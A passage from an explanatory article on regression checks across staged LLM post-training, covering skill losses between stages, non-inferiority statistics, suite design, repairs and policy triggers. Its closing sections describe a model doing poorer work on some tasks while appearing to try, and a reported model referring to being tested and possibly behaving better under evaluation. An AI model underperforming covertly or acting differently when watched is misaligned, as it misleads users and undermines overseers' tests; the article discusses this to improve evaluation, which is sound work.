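A developer who compared only the first and last columns would have concluded that the pipeline improved everything. To catch the losses, the developer needs *regression checks*, which repeat a fixed test whenever the model changes and apply a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a loss.

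The late rise in search accuracy is weak evidence that the search skill had survived. When the researchers gave the base model only the instruction training, its search accuracy doubled to 26.4%, so much of the rise may have been new learning. The base model still scored zero on AIME after the same training, so the small rebound in mathematics looks more like recovery.

### Pipelines that lost less

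NVIDIA had better results with a pipeline that used only RL after the initial SFT. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models with 8 and 14 billion weights on human preferences, instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. They conclude that later stages rarely lower the scores achieved in earlier stages. The table tracks one of the 8-billion-weight models.

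| Test | SFT | Preferences | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| Chat quality (ArenaHard) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

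The NVIDIA researchers give several reasons for the small losses. In RL the model trains on its own responses, so it keeps practising old behaviour that still earns rewards. The rewards in different subjects also overlap, since they all favour accurate answers. The team kept similar prompts out of different stages and moved from general skills to specialised ones. Even so, the model lost 20.8 points on IFEval in the preference stage, because the reward for pleasing answers conflicted with following strict instructions.

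In *ACLArena*, the search and shop stages both began with SFT, which typically moved the weights three to seven times as far as RL did. This may explain some of the difference between the two pipelines, but it can't explain all of it, because the search stage lowered the mathematics score by only 2.5 points.

NVIDIA's next pipeline had more training environments, and its scores fluctuated noticeably. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that staging the RL carefully reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. They added a repair stage in the middle of the pipeline, and to restore mathematics they chose the SFT checkpoint from before any RL. The pipeline described in *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ends with a similar repair stage, because training for one goal after another can gradually erode earlier skills.

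Most of the larger Olmo 3 thinking model's scores rose from stage to stage, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, did not keep rising. It rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after preference tuning, then fell to 74.2 after RL and 69.1 after the extended RL. Earlier in the pipeline, training on long documents had lowered the base model's average mathematics score from 69.7 to 61.4. Staged training can therefore keep most losses small, but developers can't assume it will, and even the favourable reports contain drops that a check should flag.

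### When to test, and against which model

It is safest to test at every handoff between stages, and between the SFT and RL parts of any stage that has both, because a loss found only at the end can be permanent. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes an experiment in which early RL stages limited the length of the model's responses. The model became worse at using long responses, and a final stage with the full 64,000-token limit did not fully restore that ability.

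Frequent testing is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that evaluation used 10% to 20% of their computing budget while they developed the recipe for the smaller Olmo 3 model. A developer can save money by running a small part of the test suite during a stage and the full suite when the model moves to the next stage.

Comparing the models from just before and after each stage shows which stage caused a loss, but it can miss a decline spread over several stages. NVIDIA's model lost 3.6 points on ArenaHard in the instruction stage and 2.3 in the mathematics stage. A rule allowing losses of up to four points per stage would have passed both, although the total loss was 5.9 points.

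To catch this, the developer can also compare each ability with the best earlier checkpoint for that ability. The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so the developer should score that checkpoint again in the same session as the new model. If the model already has users, the current release is a third reference, because users will notice changes from it.

### What to put in the suite

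A regression suite that tests only knowledge and reasoning will miss much of what changes. Thede and colleagues sort abilities into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They trained seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families further on legal and medical data, and compared each with its original version.

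After SFT on the legal data, the Llama models' scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% on average, but their robustness across languages fell by up to 29.4%. They were also 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns. The Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt tasks with missing information, and their answers became 39.3% less verbose. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data gave no consistent improvement, so developers still need the checks when the new data are broad.

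These results suggest that the suite should include abilities that nobody is training. A team working on legal answers will notice if those answers get worse, but may have no reason to check Thai arithmetic or tool use. The suite should also include the alignment behaviours that matter for the product, each with its own score.

Some changes in default behaviour are a matter of taste. Thede and colleagues count shorter answers as drift, but point out that whether a change is harmful depends on the application. It makes sense to have a person review any large change in style instead of setting a pass mark.

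The CapTrack suite covers 30 benchmarks with about 14,500 items in total, which makes it a practical way to find large changes across many abilities. But each benchmark has only about 480 items on average, too few to rule out small losses on any one of them.

### Ruling out a loss

Many teams pass a model if its score hasn't fallen by a statistically significant amount. This makes small tests easier to pass, because a test with very few items almost never finds a significant loss. In a *non-inferiority* test, the developer first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest loss that would be unacceptable, and passes the model only if the data rule out a loss of $\delta$ or more.

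If the new model has lost $b$ of the $n$ items and gained $c$, it passes if

$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

where SE is the standard error of the paired difference. The left side is the upper limit on the loss. If the true loss is as large as $\delta$, the model has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

The chemistry model's net loss of two points, with a standard error of 1.26, wasn't statistically significant, so the model would pass under the usual rule. The upper limit on the loss is $2 + 1.645 \times 1.26 \approx 4.1$ points, so the model fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points, or even four.

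The margin determines how many items the test needs. If the model hasn't really changed and a share $\psi$ of items flips in one direction or the other, the required number is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\psi}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha = 1.645$ sets the 5% risk of passing a model that has lost $\delta$, and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, which is the test's power. If 10% of items flip and the margin is two points,

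$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}550$$

| Items that flip | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 120 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,550 | 250 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 500 |

Most public benchmarks are too small for a strict margin. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and 10% of items flipping, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about six points. With 480 items, the average in CapTrack, it is about 3.6 points. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the random flips, which allows a smaller margin.

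The formula also assumes that the true loss is zero. If the stage actually lowers the score by one point and the margin is two points, the test needs about 6,200 items instead of 1,550 for the model to pass 80% of the time. The developer should therefore base the margin on the loss users could tolerate rather than the loss the existing test can detect.

### Fifty checks at once

With many checks, some will raise an alarm by chance. If a suite contains 50 ordinary tests for a loss, each run at the 5% level, an unchanged model will trigger $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$ false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A team that has to investigate two or three false alarms after every stage will probably start ignoring them.

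Using non-inferiority tests throughout would cause more false alarms. In those tests, 5% is the risk of passing a bad model. At 80% power, an unchanged model fails each test 20% of the time, or an average of ten tests out of 50.

One solution is to divide the suite into a few *blocking* checks, which can stop a release, and many *screening* checks, which only prompt a closer look. The blocking checks use non-inferiority tests with enough items for 99% power, which is just under 4,000 items if the margin is two points and 10% of items flip. An unchanged model passes five such checks about 95% of the time. Each test can use the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of blocking checks, because the model has to pass every one. If it has lost two points on any of them, its chance of passing the whole set is at most 5%.

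The other 45 checks can use ordinary tests for a loss. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But with 1,550 items and 10% of them flipping, it would cut the chance of detecting a real two-point loss from 80% to about 28%.

A better option is to keep the 5% level and repeat any flagged test on fresh items. An unchanged model would trigger 2.25 flags on average, of which about 0.1 would recur in the repeat test. If the repeat uses 4,000 items, it confirms a real two-point loss 99% of the time, so the two steps detect 79% of such losses.

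### A filled-in check sheet

Suppose a company has trained its chemistry model on customer-service transcripts and wants to release the resulting model. The company wrote down the items, references and rules before training began. The numbers in this sheet are invented.

| Check | Items | Compared with | Rule | Lost / gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4,000 | Best earlier checkpoint | Block unless upper limit is below 2 points | 210 / 190 | Limit 1.3: pass |
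| Refusing dangerous requests | 4,000 | Current release | Block unless upper limit is below 1 point | 116 / 24 | Limit 2.8: block |
| Answering harmless requests | 4,000 | Current release | Block unless upper limit is below 2 points | 60 / 96 | Gain of 0.9: pass |
| Answers in other languages | 1,550 | Model before this stage | Flag if $z$ is above 1.645 | 101 / 70 | $z = 2.4$: flag |
| Other languages, fresh items | 4,000 | Model before this stage | Confirm if $z$ is above 1.645 | 205 / 200 | $z = 0.2$: clear |
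| Tool use | 1,550 | Model before this stage | Flag if $z$ is above 1.645 | 80 / 75 | $z = 0.4$: clear |
| Length of answers | 500 | Current release | Review if it changes by more than 20% | – | 35% shorter: review |

The model can't be released because it lost 2.3 points on refusals, and the true loss could be as high as 2.8. Averaging the first three rows would have hidden this loss, since the chemistry score barely changed and the model answered more harmless requests than before. The language flag was probably a false alarm. Someone still has to decide whether customers will mind the shorter answers.

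### Blocking, repairing and re-testing

When a blocking check fails, the pipeline should by default stop and return to the last checkpoint that passed. But without exceptions, this rule would have halted NVIDIA's pipeline after the preference stage, when IFEval had fallen by 20.8 points. The next stage raised the score well above its starting level. A developer who expects a temporary loss can allow for it by specifying in advance which later stage should repair it and what score the model must then reach. In *ACLArena*, such an exception for search would have expired with the model at 33.5%, still 11.7 points below its peak.

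The easiest repair is often to change the stage that caused the regression and run it again. In an early Olmo 3 experiment, a long-document stage with 66% long material lowered other scores by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered them by 0.8. NVIDIA reordered its stages, putting instruction training before preference training in its second pipeline, because the instruction stage harmed chat quality more than the preference stage harmed instruction following. Another option is to replay earlier training data during the stage.

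If the stage is too expensive to repeat, the developer can use earlier checkpoints as teachers. In *on-policy distillation*, the damaged model writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token. Yang and colleagues give token $y_t$ the training signal

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 10%, the signal is $\log 5 \approx 1.6$, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 2% and the student 20%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher of this kind as a memory of an earlier training stage.

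The method is fast because it provides a training signal for every token, whereas ordinary RL gives one reward to a whole response. Yang and colleagues' repair typically needed only 40 to 50 updates. The method's weakness is that the model learns only from what it still writes, so the teacher cannot reward a useful kind of search query that the model has stopped producing altogether.

ACLArena compares several ways to repair its final model. One is distillation with an extra term that preserves the teacher's alternatives wherever the teacher was uncertain. Another is SFT on successful responses from four specialist models, each trained on one task. The paper also tests averaging the weights of the four stage checkpoints, and a design of its own that gives each task a separate LoRA adapter and routes each request to the right one.

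| Model | Mathematics | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Repaired by distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Repaired by SFT | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Averaged weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Separate adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

SFT raised the search score above its earlier peak of 45.2% but lowered the instruction score by 31.2 points. Distillation had smaller side effects here. But in another experiment, the researchers repaired the model straight after the shop stage, using only the search checkpoint as the teacher. The search score rose from 14.6% to 48.4%, while the shop score fell from 34.0% to 15.8%. The paper says this largely preserved the shop skill, but its own figures contradict that. Four of the figures for that run are also identical to those for the SFT repair, so one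 of the two sets may contain a copying error.

A repair is another training stage, so the developer has to rerun the full suite, not only the check that failed. Separate adapters avoid much of the conflict, but they add a router that can send a request to the wrong adapter and needs its own checks.

### Tuning to the suite

Each time a team uses the suite to choose between repairs, the scores become less trustworthy. Suppose a team tries 20 repairs with no real effect and keeps the one with the best score. On a test with 1,550 items, 10% of which flip between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in score is about 0.8 points. The chosen repair will therefore appear to gain about 1.5 points by luck, which would hide most of a two-point loss.

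Choosing checkpoints by their scores has the same effect. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute many of the small changes between their stages to evaluation noise and checkpoint selection. They are probably right, but readers can't tell which changes have these causes unless a rule for deciding was set beforehand.

The main defence is to hide some tests from the developers. Ettinger and colleagues used one long-document test, RULER, during development and kept another, HELMET, for the finished model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the previous generation of Olmo models, also reports scores on a separate suite of unseen tests. In a company, a different team can hold the private test items and report only whether the model passed. Repeated attempts would still leak information, so that team should limit them and replace the items from time to time.

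Published figures on how much scores vary between runs help to spot implausible claims. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models and found that scores typically varied by 1.5 points on GPQA and 1.2 on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.2 on MMLU. A one-point gain on GPQA after a repair is therefore weak evidence of improvement, while a one-point fall on MMLU is much less likely to be noise.

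### What rules and company policies require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, which they can define by time, training compute or development stage. They also have to update their report on a model's risks if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example because further post-training has changed the model's capabilities.

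Company policies have used similar triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, as well as smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

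These triggers are mainly meant to catch models that have become more dangerous by becoming more capable. A short fine-tuning stage that weakens refusals uses little compute and may add no capability, so a trigger based on compute or capability could miss it. Developers should therefore run their own regression checks after every change to the weights, however small.

### Losses that only matched tasks reveal

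A new release can also be worse than the old one in a way that general scores don't show. OpenAI reported at the release of GPT-6 Astra that the model was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. A new model with an overall result like this could still be worse than its predecessor at one kind of work.

A low score on that work wouldn't prove a regression, because the tasks might simply be hard. A developer can check with *matched tasks*, which give the model the same work under two descriptions. Suppose the old release completes 62% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt says that they are for a bank, and 60% when it says that they are for a tobacco company. The new release completes 70% and 61%. The regression is the change in the gap between the two descriptions:

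$$(70 - 61) - (62 - 60) = 7 \text{ points}$$

Comparing the two descriptions controls for task difficulty, and subtracting the old model's gap controls for any effect the wording has on both models. An ordinary check would have passed the new release, because both of its scores went up.

The developer should count open refusals separately from work that the model did badly while appearing to try. A user who gets a refusal knows to look for help elsewhere, but one who gets poor work may not notice the problem.

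A model that recognises a check may also behave better during it than in real use. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported that references to being tested appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this limited what its tests could show. Matched tasks taken from ordinary work are harder to recognise as tests. Users may notice problems that no test covers, so a developer should make it easy for them to report when a new release seems worse, and turn those reports into new checks.
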